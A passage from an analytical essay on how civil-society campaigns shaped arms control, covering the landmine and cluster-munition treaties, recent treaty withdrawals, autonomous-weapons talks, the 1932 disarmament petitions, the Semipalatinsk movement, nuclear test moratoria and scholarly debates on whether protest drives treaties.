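The Nobel Committee called the treaty "to a considerable extent a result" of the campaign's work. An early assessment by JCIE, a Japanese policy institute, went further, saying that civil society had for the first time organised a security treaty over the objections of the major military powers. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams gives more of the credit to the partnership between governments and civil society, saying the treaty shows that small and middle powers can work with civil society.

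Other causes also helped. After the Cold War, Western armies no longer expected to defend Germany against a Soviet invasion, so they needed minefields less. Some politicians also acted early. In October 1992, the month the campaign began, the US Congress stopped the export of anti-personnel mines on the initiative of Senator Patrick Leahy, though the veterans' foundation was already working with him. The choice of Canadian minister may also have mattered, since another might well have closed the 1996 conference with only a statement of good intentions.

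These causes alone would not easily have produced a total ban by the end of 1997. Without the campaign, governments would probably have stopped at the Geneva rules, which they had just spent more than two years preparing. Axworthy could risk setting a deadline because a network in dozens of countries was ready to press governments to meet it. This is unusually good evidence that campaigners can change an outcome, but much weaker evidence that mass protest can. It fits well with Knopf's view that moral argument was the campaigners' main tool.

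Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists conditions that matter in civil society campaigns on security, including uncertainty about what policy should be, an issue that campaigners can reframe, substantial resources and strategic partnerships. The landmine campaign had all four.

### Stockpiles, casualties and the states outside

The treaty's clearest result is the destruction of stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual research report, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Clearance has been slower. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026, but members had hoped to finish by 2025. Of the 32 countries whose clearance deadlines are still running, 26 have been clearing mines for 20 years or more. In 2025 deminers worldwide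 cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, formerly the Mines Advisory Group.

Casualties fell for more than a decade and then rose. The figures below cover people killed or injured by mines of all kinds and other explosives left over from war. The earlier figures are rounded because researchers revised them as new reports came in.

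| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,200 |
| 2013 | About 3,500 |
| 2016 | About 9,400 |
| 2020 | About 7,100 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

The treaty should not be credited with the whole difference between the 26,000 casualties a year of the early 1990s and the 3,500 of 2013. The earlier figure was an estimate, while the later ones count only the cases that researchers could find. Several wars also ended in those years, including those in Angola and Sri Lanka. Still, the mines that armies destroyed can no longer injure anyone, and the treaty also brought in money for clearance.

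The rise since 2013 came mainly from places and groups that the treaty does not bind. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria for 2025, together just over half of the world total. Neither country is a party to the treaty. In Syria, people were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. Mines made by armed groups caused the most casualties in 2024, at 2,077. But factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

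Many countries that never joined the treaty still changed their behaviour. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Landmine Monitor listed 12 possible producers, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be active. The United States has made almost no use of the weapon since 1991 and is one of the three largest donors to mine clearance, though its restraint may be due as much to the wars it chose to fight as to the treaty. But in November and December 2024 it announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, apparently ending the export ban that Leahy had started.

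This informal influence has limits. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Myanmar's army has increased its use of mines in the past two years, and Landmine Monitor reports use by Iran and North Korea along their borders.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The first countries to leave the treaty were all neighbours of Russia. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since the start of 2025, and the treaty now has 162 members.

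All five governments cited the Russian threat. Finland based its decision on its defence needs in a worse security environment, according to Counter-IED Report, a trade publication on explosive devices. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, said Poland aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours. Finland and Poland joined the treaty in 2012 and had each destroyed about a million mines, though Poland destroyed most of its stock before joining.

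The war in Ukraine had weakened one of the campaign's best arguments, that anti-personnel mines had little military value. In 1996 the ICRC could point to decades of conflicts in which they had rarely been decisive. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian counter-offensive. The main obstacle to vehicles in these minefields was anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, but anti-personnel mines made it slower and more dangerous for engineers to clear a path. Governments that expected to face the Russian army no longer thought the weapon they were giving up was marginal.

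Campaigners reply that mines will mostly hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Landmine Monitor (2025) quotes its editor, Mark Hiznay, warning that clearing mined land and assisting the victims can take decades and enormous resources. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls on other members to condemn the withdrawals. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty, so such a border does not make withdrawal inevitable.

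The campaign could do little to stop the five departures. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, and the lower house of Poland's parliament voted 413 to 15. A network of specialists had persuaded governments to join when the public cared little about mines. When voters began to fear an invasion, the network had no mass movement in those countries to make leaving politically difficult.

Ukraine's position is different because it is at war. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the country is then in an armed conflict, the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that Ukraine announced a withdrawal on 29 June 2025. In July, Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an "asymmetric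 advantage". Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty permits no suspension, since its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines.

Ukraine was already in breach of the treaty before the invasion because it had missed a 2010 deadline to destroy its stockpile. Landmine Monitor found growing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale remains unclear. Ukrainian authorities reported in February 2026 that mines and other explosives might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country.

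### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Other campaigners soon copied the Ottawa method, first against cluster munitions, which are bombs and rockets that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode act much like mines. By UN estimates, Israel scattered about four million bomblets over southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. A failure rate of 10 to 25 per cent would have left between 400,000 and one million unexploded.

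That November, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. A coalition of campaign groups worked with them, as the ICBL had ten years earlier. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted a treaty in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December. MAG's statement on the treaty's anniversary (2026) describes the treaty as inspired by the mine ban. The two campaigns merged their organisations in 2011, according to ICBL-CMC's *30 Years of Civil Society Mine Action* (2022).

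The cluster munitions treaty permits weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is heavy, aims at a single target and can destroy and disable itself. This exception made the treaty easier for some European armies to accept. The treaty also lets members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which mattered to countries in NATO.

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. The stigma against cluster munitions also influenced some companies in countries outside the treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine since 2023. Lithuania withdrew from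 the treaty in March 2025. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new threats of procurement and proliferation.

Campaigners then tried the method on nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, again focused on what the weapons do to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, then voted to open negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members.

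None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. No ally that relies on American nuclear protection has joined either. The table compares what the members of each treaty had to give up.

| Treaty | Weapons destroyed by members | Main holders outside |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | More than 55 million mines | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
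| Cluster munitions, 2008 | About 1.5 million munitions | US, Russia, China |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | None | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The number of members is therefore a poor measure of what a treaty achieves. Dozens of middle-sized countries had stocks of mines, and many of the countries with casualties could join and get help with clearance. A mine ban was useful to them even if Russia ignored it. The nuclear treaty also promises help for people harmed by nuclear use or testing, but its members had no warheads to destroy.

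Supporters of the nuclear treaty expect it to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful and discouraging banks from financing them. They also hope it will change opinion in nuclear-armed and allied countries, and researchers have begun to measure this effect with survey experiments. The landmine case gives these hopes some support, since the United States largely followed a ban it had refused to sign. But American commanders could manage without anti-personnel mines, while nuclear-armed governments regard their arsenals as essential to survival. Yusupov reports that these governments have continued to resist disarmament and have increased spending on their arsenals.

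### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva decision

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. Human Rights Watch and other groups started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, with Jody Williams among its leaders. The groups wanted rules in place before armies came to depend on the weapons. Talks began in 2014 within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that had failed to ban mines.

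In 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted governments to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this to a CCW conference in Geneva in November. Any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. On 21 November they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

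Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it less favourably. The decision moves the talks from general discussion towards a text, but Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reports that humanitarian groups warn military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

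Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons could now leave the existing talks and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Axworthy did with landmines. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on these weapons, with Russia among the three against. Countries are much more willing to vote for talks than to sign a ban, but even half of the 166 would be enough for a treaty.

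Such a treaty would face problems that the landmine campaign did not. There are few confirmed attacks by fully autonomous weapons, whereas surgeons could count the victims of mines. Armies in the 1990s had begun to regard anti-personnel mines as dispensable, but the leading powers now expect autonomy to decide battles. Verification would also be harder. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval for each attack, because the difference can lie entirely in the software.

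A treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still keep its members from building or importing these weapons, discourage some companies, and complicate joint operations with American forces. It would do little to slow competition among those three countries, which is a more serious limit in AI scenarios where safety depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Waiting for them to join also has a drawback, because each year of talks gives more armies time to acquire the weapons and reasons to keep them. The landmine campaigners waited only five months after the disappointing Geneva agreement of May 1996 before Axworthy offered them another route to a ban.

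## Two cases that test the pattern: the 1932 disarmament petitions and Semipalatinsk

More than eight million people signed petitions to the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, but the campaign ended without any agreement. It was much larger than the landmine campaign that began sixty years later, so its failure helps to show what a movement needs besides numbers. The campaign against Soviet nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, which began in 1989, raises the separate question of whether mass protest can lead to arms control in a one-party state.

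### The petitions to Geneva

The League of Nations had been planning the conference since 1926. By 1932 the Great Depression had made armaments harder to afford, and US President Herbert Hoover supported the conference for economic reasons, according to EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference*.

In May 1930 the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom launched a worldwide petition for disarmament, according to the London School of Economics. Thirteen other international organisations and an American federation joined the effort. The *Statement of the Women's International Organisations* (1932), from the organisations' Disarmament Committee, reports more than eight million signatures, from men as well as women. The women's league collected about six million of them, according to Arming All Sides' *Women Take on the World Disarmament Conference* (2014). Britain supplied 2,120,000,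 according to British Official Wireless' *Monster Petition*, or about one for every 22 people in the country.

On 6 February women representing 56 countries walked up the conference hall in a long line and piled the petitions beside the platform. The International Museum of Women's *The women's peace petition at the World Disarmament Conference, Geneva, 1932* (2008) points out that the scene was more striking because Japanese planes were bombing China at the time. Signatures kept arriving afterwards, and the total passed nine million.

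The petitions asked for world disarmament as soon as possible. Later that month the organisers agreed to demand that governments abolish military aircraft and offensive weapons, destroy their chemical weapons, limit their military budgets and accept supervision by a permanent commission. They also wanted disarmament "on the basis of equal rights and security for all nations". Germany was demanding equal rights and France was demanding security, so the organisers had endorsed each country's main demand without explaining how to satisfy both.

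### Why the conference failed

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and denied it tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The treaty described these limits as a step towards general disarmament. German governments therefore argued that other countries should accept similar limits or let Germany rearm.

France feared military equality with Germany because Germany had about 65 million people and France about 42 million. If each could mobilise a tenth of its people in a war, Germany would have 2.3 million more soldiers, however small the two peacetime armies were. French governments therefore wanted security guarantees before they disarmed. They proposed an international force, which Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States rejected, according to Arming All Sides. Britain and the United States, whose help mattered most to the French,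 would not promise to fight for France.

The delegates also tried to ban only offensive weapons, but they could not agree which weapons were offensive. Britain and the United States wanted to keep battleships and abolish submarines, which threatened their large fleets. Countries with small navies tended to see submarines as defensive and battleships as offensive. Germany argued that any weapon Versailles had denied it must be offensive. British Official Wireless' *Public Opinion* reported that Lord Cecil, a British campaigner who spoke for League of Nations societies in 36 countries, asked the conference to abolish submarines, tanks, bombers and warships over 10,000 tons. His list closely matched the Versailles restrictions, so it would have given Germany much of the equality it wanted without giving France a guarantee.

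Germany left the talks in the summer of 1932 and returned that December, after the other main powers had accepted its equality in principle. Adolf Hitler became chancellor the following month. In the final negotiations, Britain, France, Italy and the United States offered not to increase their armaments for four years, after which Germany could rearm to their level. Arming All Sides' *Feminists take on the world* reports that the Germans instead demanded immediate equality in "defensive weapons". On 14 October 1933 Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference and the League. A month later he held a plebiscite on the decision, without a free press or opposition parties, and announced that 95 per cent of voters had approved. The conference faded out in 1934.

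The petitioners had numbers and elite allies. Arthur Henderson, the conference's president, urged them not to relax their efforts, and Hoover proposed deep cuts. But there were no terms that both France and Germany preferred to having no agreement. In 1963, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev both preferred a partial test ban to none, and in 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev both preferred eliminating intermediate-range missiles to keeping them. The willing governments in 1932 also could not go ahead without the others, as governments later did with landmines, because France would gain little from disarming alongside Belgium or Denmark while Germany rearmed.

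A compromise may have been possible in April 1932, when the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, privately suggested fairly modest terms and American and British leaders responded well. But the French prime minister did not attend the talks, and Brüning lost office at the end of May. More public pressure in Britain might have helped if it had persuaded the government to guarantee French security, but many people who signed the disarmament petitions would have disliked a new military commitment. Once Hitler was in power, the Nazis suppressed the German peace organisations, and no movement could put pressure on the German government, which mattered most.

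### A poet's appeal in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, from 1949 onwards. People in nearby villages mostly did not know the risks, according to History Workshop's *Soviet Internationalism and Kazakh Grassroots Activism*.

On 12 and 17 February 1989, underground tests at Semipalatinsk released radioactive gas, which Geiger counters detected in a military settlement. Olzhas Suleimenov, a popular poet who led the Kazakh writers' union, was running for the new Soviet parliament. On 26 February he used television time meant for his election speech to condemn the tests and call viewers to a meeting two days later in Alma-Ata, the Kazakh capital. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing* puts attendance at 5,000, while UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban negotiations, says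 tens of thousands. The meeting founded a movement that, by its own count, collected more than a million signatures in March, in a republic of about 16 million people.

The founders named the movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the main American and Soviet test sites. The Nevada site is on the tribal lands of the Western Shoshone, a Native American people, and the movement's logo showed a Western Shoshone man beside a Kazakh elder. In the spring of 1990 a Kazakh activist and a Western Shoshone representative toured the western United States with American Peace Test, a group that organised civil disobedience at the Nevada site. The movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, as Forsberg had with the freeze, so its opponents could not easily accuse it of wanting to disarm only the Soviet Union.

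In late summer 1989, 50,000 people rallied on the steppe of eastern Kazakhstan, according to *Long live the test ban* (Kruzman, 2024). That October, coal miners in the industrial city of Karaganda warned that they would strike if the tests continued. The military set off another explosion on 19 October. According to *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025), the miners and activists then declared that one more test would start a strike, joined by all the republic's major enterprises, that would last until the Soviet president ended testing by decree. The Soviet Union never tested at Semipalatinsk again.

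Supporters credit the movement with stopping 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. The Soviet Union carried out only seven that year, down from 16 in 1988, but the Arms Control Association attributed the decline to budgets as well as political pressure. The military then moved its testing to Novaya Zemlya, a less convenient Arctic site, and exploded a bomb there on 24 October 1990. This is better evidence that protest mattered, because Moscow would have had no reason to move if it had stopped at Semipalatinsk only to save money or because it no longer wanted to test.

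### Why Moscow gave way

In December 1986, students in Alma-Ata protested when Moscow appointed an outsider to run Kazakhstan, and the authorities brutally suppressed them. Suleimenov's movement began in the same city only 26 months later. By then Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, had given journalists and citizens more freedom to criticise the state. The 1989 elections also gave Suleimenov his television appearance and then a seat in parliament, where he could put the movement's demands to the country's leaders.

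The movement's leaders were also insiders. Suleimenov and his deputy, Murat Auezov, had worked for official bodies that built ties with writers in Asia and Africa. History Workshop argues that this standing helped them win institutional support and mobilise the public, though village teachers and other local organisers did much of the work.

Gorbachev had also wanted to stop testing. He declared a moratorium in August 1985 and kept it for 19 months, then resumed testing because his military pressed him to and the United States refused to join. The protesters were therefore demanding what he had already tried to do, and they strengthened his side of an argument within the government. On 23 October 1989, four days after the last test at Semipalatinsk, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, supported their demands, according to the Nevada-Semipalatinsk Antinuclear Movement's *Chronology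 of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990).

As Moscow's control weakened, Kazakh officials had more reason to listen to their own public. In November 1989 the Kazakh parliament voted unanimously to ask Moscow to consider closing the site. Moscow promised to close it by 1993. In August 1991 a failed coup against Gorbachev by Communist hardliners destroyed most of the central government's remaining authority. On 29 August, eight days after the coup collapsed, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site by decree.

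Nazarbayev's official story gives him much of the credit. Kamila Smagulova, a historian of the movement, told Sorbello and Fisk that it seriously understates the activists' role. The dates support her on the more important point, because the explosions had stopped almost two years before the decree. But the collapse of Soviet power explains why Kazakhstan could make the closure permanent. The protesters succeeded against a one-party state whose leader had already decided to tolerate criticism, and they might well have failed if the state had still been willing to use force, as it had in 1986.

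### The moratoria of 1991 and 1992

On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev announced a new one-year moratorium. Semipalatinsk had closed, and his remaining test site, Novaya Zemlya, was attracting protests. A year earlier, four Greenpeace campaigners had landed there and measured high radiation before Soviet forces arrested them. But protest was only one cause of the moratorium, which was also part of Gorbachev's reply to large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that George H. W. Bush had announced the week before.

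France followed with its own pause in testing on 8 April 1992. In regional elections that March, the French Greens, who opposed nuclear testing, had won almost 15 per cent of the vote, while President François Mitterrand's Socialists did badly. CEA (2026), the French atomic energy commission, instead attributes the pause to the easing of tensions after the Cold War. Both explanations are plausible. The Greens' success explains the timing better, while the end of the Cold War made a pause less risky. Mitterrand said that France would have to resume testing if other countries did not stop, so he may not have expected the pause to last.

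In the United States, Congress made the decision, against the president's wishes. Gorbachev's first moratorium had helped American campaigners collect more than a million signatures in three months, according to Cortright's *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (2025). In 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for all but the smallest tests, but the Senate did not agree. In June 1992 the House approved a one-year moratorium by a similar margin, 237 to 167, and this time the Senate passed its own version, 68 to 26.

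The main change between the two votes was the end of the Cold War. The public campaigned more in 1986, and a Soviet moratorium was in force both times. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, could argue that an American pause would help Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, resist his own generals. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported both this argument and the view of the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, that the measure was irresponsible.

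The campaign still influenced what Congress did. Mike Kopetski, who led the effort in the House, had taken part in the Nevada protests, and Mark Hatfield, who led it in the Senate, had sponsored the freeze resolution ten years earlier. They had a proposal ready when the Cold War ended, and they attached it to a spending bill that contained money for Texas, Bush's home state, a month before a presidential election. Cortright says Bush faced a veto-proof majority, but neither chamber reached two thirds in the September votes, which UNIDIR records as 55 to 40 and 224 to 151. Attaching the proposal to the spending bill therefore probably mattered more than Cortright suggests. Bush signed the bill on 2 October, calling the restrictions on testing "highly objectionable".

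The law stopped American tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more for limited purposes, and ended testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. In the spring of 1993 officials asked Bill Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15. She called in outside experts, including von Hippel, who describes the meeting in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). He recalls that the director of one weapons laboratory offered, in effect, to accept a halt if the laboratories received as much money for not testing as for testing. O'Leary decided the tests were unnecessary, and in July Clinton extended the moratorium. Campaigners had organised thousands of letters supporting the extension, but the technical review and the promise of money made it easier for him to overrule the Pentagon.

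### The 1995 protests and the test ban treaty

Talks on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994. In May 1995, as part of a deal that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, the nuclear powers promised to finish the talks by 1996 and to show "utmost restraint" in the meantime. China tested a bomb days later. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the South Pacific.

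People demonstrated in Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Germany and Sweden, and shoppers in many countries boycotted French wine. In July French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship near the test site, and television stations around the world broadcast the footage. Chirac had expected governments to object, but the public anger surprised him. According to an American diplomat's later account, Chirac asked an aide why nobody had told him it was the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

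France tested anyway, but stopped in January 1996 after six explosions. The protests may have had more effect on the treaty. Negotiators were still arguing over whether to allow very small explosions, and the Pentagon wanted to permit tests of up to 500 tons, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. On 10 August 1995 France told the conference that it would accept a ban with no such exception. Clinton announced the same position the next day.

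In her history for UNIDIR, Rebecca Johnson, who had campaigned for the ban herself, says the protests led directly to Clinton's decision. But there were other causes. A week before the decision, a panel of government advisers had reported that small tests would do little to keep American warheads reliable. Clinton also promised generous funding for the weapons laboratories, which reduced their opposition. American groups had sent the government more than 35,000 letters in under two months, and many non-nuclear countries were refusing to accept any threshold. The protests probably made it more embarrassing for Clinton to defend an exception for small tests, while the advisers' report made it easier for him to give up the exception.

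In August 1996 India blocked the finished text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where every government at the negotiations had a veto. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, and Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September.

The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Most Americans supported it, but few were campaigning for it. Von Hippel recounts that a Republican senator, Jon Kyl, had secretly persuaded colleagues to commit to opposing it. The majority leader, Trent Lott, then allowed so little time for hearings and debate that the treaty's supporters could not mobilise the public before the vote.

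## What the cases share and where they differ

Petitions with more than eight million signatures led to no agreement in 1932, but a few crowded meetings near American cities in 1969 helped to get a missile system moved within weeks. The table compares the seven main campaigns. The years run from the start of mass mobilisation to the agreement.

| Campaign | Demand | Peak mobilisation | Years to agreement | Elite allies | Other side | Verification problem | What the movement got | Strongest rival explanation |
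|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament petitions, 1930–32 | General disarmament | Over 8 million signatures | No agreement | Hoover, the conference president | France and Germany wanted incompatible terms | Supervision, never settled | Nothing lasting | None needed |
| Test ban, 1954–63 | End all tests | 32 million signatures in Japan | 4 to the pause, 9 to the treaty | Scientists, allied governments | Refused inspectors, then accepted a partial ban | Underground tests resemble earthquakes | No more superpower tests in the atmosphere | Missile crisis, Soviet split with China |
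| Missile defence sites, 1968–72 | Move the bases or cancel the system | Over 1,000 at one meeting | About 3 | Half the Senate, former science advisers | Wanted limits on defences | Small, since satellites could check | Bases moved, nationwide defences banned | Nixon's wish to limit Soviet missiles |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Mutual halt to testing, production and deployment | Nearly 1 million in New York | No freeze; 11 to START I | House majority, some senators | Endorsed a freeze, left the talks in 1983 | A very broad ban to check | Earlier talks, milder language, fewer MX missiles | Reagan's own views |
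| European missiles, 1981–87 | No new NATO missiles | About 1 million in West Germany | 6 | Opposition parties, nervous NATO governments | Refused until Gorbachev | Mobile missiles, solved by inspections | Missiles arrived, then a treaty removed them | Gorbachev's aims |
| Landmines, 1992–97 | Total ban | 1.7 million signatures | 5 | Canada, Austria, Norway, the Red Cross | Largest powers stayed out | Small | Total ban among members | Armies needed mines less after the Cold War |
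| Semipalatinsk, 1989–91 | Close the site, end all tests | Over 1 million signatures | Under 1 to the last test, 2 to closure | Kazakh parliament, Soviet foreign minister | United States tested until 1992 | None for a single site | Site closed | Gorbachev's wish to stop, Soviet collapse |

The size of a protest movement is a poor guide to what it achieved. At least for treaties between rivals, the other government's position better explains when they were signed. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties in 1972 and 1987, the protests were well past their peak, but the Soviet government wanted an agreement.

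Only the landmine and Semipalatinsk campaigns got most of what they asked for, and neither needed a rival's consent. Willing governments could ban mines without Russia, and Moscow could close its own test site. Where two rivals had to agree, the movements got less than they had demanded or waited years for it.

### Was protest the critical factor?

Lawrence Wittner makes the strongest claim for these movements. *Confronting the Bomb*, a report of his talk at the Wilson Center, summarises his view that public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, was "the critical factor" in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. He identifies three waves of protest, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and around 1980, each more influential than the last, and he sees more vigorous arms control at their peaks. *Peace through Protest?*, Bone's review of one of his books, explains that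 Wittner had campaigned himself and thought the campaigning had been ineffectual until he read the government archives.

His best evidence comes from those archives. In March 1958, Eisenhower privately acknowledged that the new nuclear weapons were not "as powerful as is world opinion today" in forcing the United States to adopt certain policies.

A movement can apparently influence governments for some years after it shrinks, because officials remember it. In Peace Magazine, Wittner describes how the American and British governments wanted to upgrade their short-range nuclear weapons in Europe at the end of the 1980s, after the marches had ended. Several West European governments resisted because they feared that the protests would return. James Baker, the American secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that NATO "could not afford another crisis over deploying nuclear weapons", and Washington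 agreed to negotiate instead.

The correlation between protest and treaties is much weaker than these examples suggest. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) lists 15 major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. If the second wave of protest lasted from 1958 to 1965 and the third from 1979 to 1989, only three of the 15 date from a wave: the 1963 test ban, SALT II and the INF Treaty. None dates from the first wave, and negotiators had done most of the work on SALT II before protest revived. The quiet decade from the mid-1960s produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two agreements of 1972 and a limit on the size of underground tests.

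*Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009) treats the agreements of the late 1960s and 1970s as a later result of the second wave of protest. Protest may well have delayed effects, but the delay would have to be at least seven years to include the agreements of 1972. If both waves had effects for that long, the waves and the years after them would cover 33 of the 39 years from 1958 to 1996, and almost any treaty in that period would seem to confirm that protest drives arms control agreements.

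Counting signatures is crude because it gives minor and major treaties the same weight. It also does not test Wittner's wider claim that protest discouraged governments from using nuclear weapons, and discouraged some, such as Sweden and Switzerland, from building them. That claim may be true even if he is wrong that treaties tend to come when protest peaks.

Two former officials who commented on Wittner's talk at the Wilson Center broadly agreed with his argument but thought he went too far. David Patterson, who had edited the State Department's published records, called the movement one of several important factors. Riveles, the former negotiator, said that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement every day. But he remembered officials who had plenty of freedom to act and used moves such as the zero option to win over the public, not the "beleaguered, apprehensive officials"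 of Wittner's book.

A largely admiring review in New Politics also finds that Wittner sometimes overstates the movement's successes. Its example is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey only if Khrushchev kept the deal secret. That condition forced Khrushchev to accept public humiliation or risk war, so the crisis is weak evidence that public opinion had made Kennedy conciliatory. Bone adds that Soviet nuclear policy was much better shielded from public opinion than Western policy. This is a serious problem for Wittner's argument, because the timing of the 1963 and 1987 treaties depended mainly on Moscow.

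Freeman argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that grassroots campaigners and nuclear abolitionists in government, including Reagan and Gorbachev, together moved the superpowers from limiting their arsenals to reducing them. An Air University review of the book finds the connection between the activists' ideas and policy less clear in places.

Knopf's finding that protest affects the agenda but not the details of a deal is narrower than Wittner's and fits the superpower cases better. In Knopf's account, the freeze campaign created a general demand to do something, and Reagan's officials entered talks sooner than they had planned. The fallout protests promoted one proposal, a test ban, which Eisenhower had to put ahead of his own arms control ideas, such as Atoms for Peace.

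The landmine treaty does not fit Knopf's rule, since campaigners attended the negotiations and helped keep exceptions out of the text, but he limits the rule to Cold War talks between Washington and Moscow. The zero option is a harder case for him because it probably came partly from the protesters' banners and became the central term of the INF Treaty.

### Why movements grow and shrink

Meyer describes a cycle in which a protest movement's success helps to end the movement. The cycle begins when a government departs from established policy and stops listening to expert critics, who then turn to the public. Organisers build a broad coalition around a simple demand. Politicians respond by softening their language or opening talks. Once politicians seem able to manage the danger, people have less reason to keep protesting, and the coalition breaks up. Policy often returns roughly to where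 it was before the change that provoked the protest.

The cycle matches what happened after the 1963 treaty, after Nixon moved the missile defence bases and after Reagan changed his tone in 1984. It matches the European missile protests less well, because they shrank after governments had deployed the missiles. Defeat, like concessions, can end a movement. The landmine campaign continued after it succeeded, probably because it was a network of professional organisations with a treaty to monitor.

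If Meyer is right, a list of treaties understates what movements achieve. A campaign that returns policy to where it was may have prevented something worse without producing an agreement. This also makes his theory harder to test, because historians have to judge what the government would otherwise have done.

### Protest and party platforms

Heaney's study of party platforms covers both parties' platforms for the 20 presidential elections from 1944 to 2020, 40 observations in all, rather than a few famous cases. Heaney coded every paragraph that mentioned nuclear weapons as favourable, opposed or neutral, and subtracted the number opposed from the number favourable. He then compared these scores with the number of *New York Times* articles on anti-nuclear protest in the year before each election. He also accounted for which party held the White House and for the Doomsday Clock, an expert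 group's estimate of nuclear danger.

He found no clear relationship between protest and platforms for the two parties together, but when he allowed the relationship to differ by party, the platforms moved in opposite directions. He estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in protest coverage, or about 38 articles, is associated with a Democratic platform about 2.5 points more anti-nuclear and a Republican one about 3.5 points more pro-nuclear. These are moderate shifts, since the standard deviation of the platform scores is 7.4 points. If protest does push the parties apart, it could help put a treaty on the agenda but also make it harder to win the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

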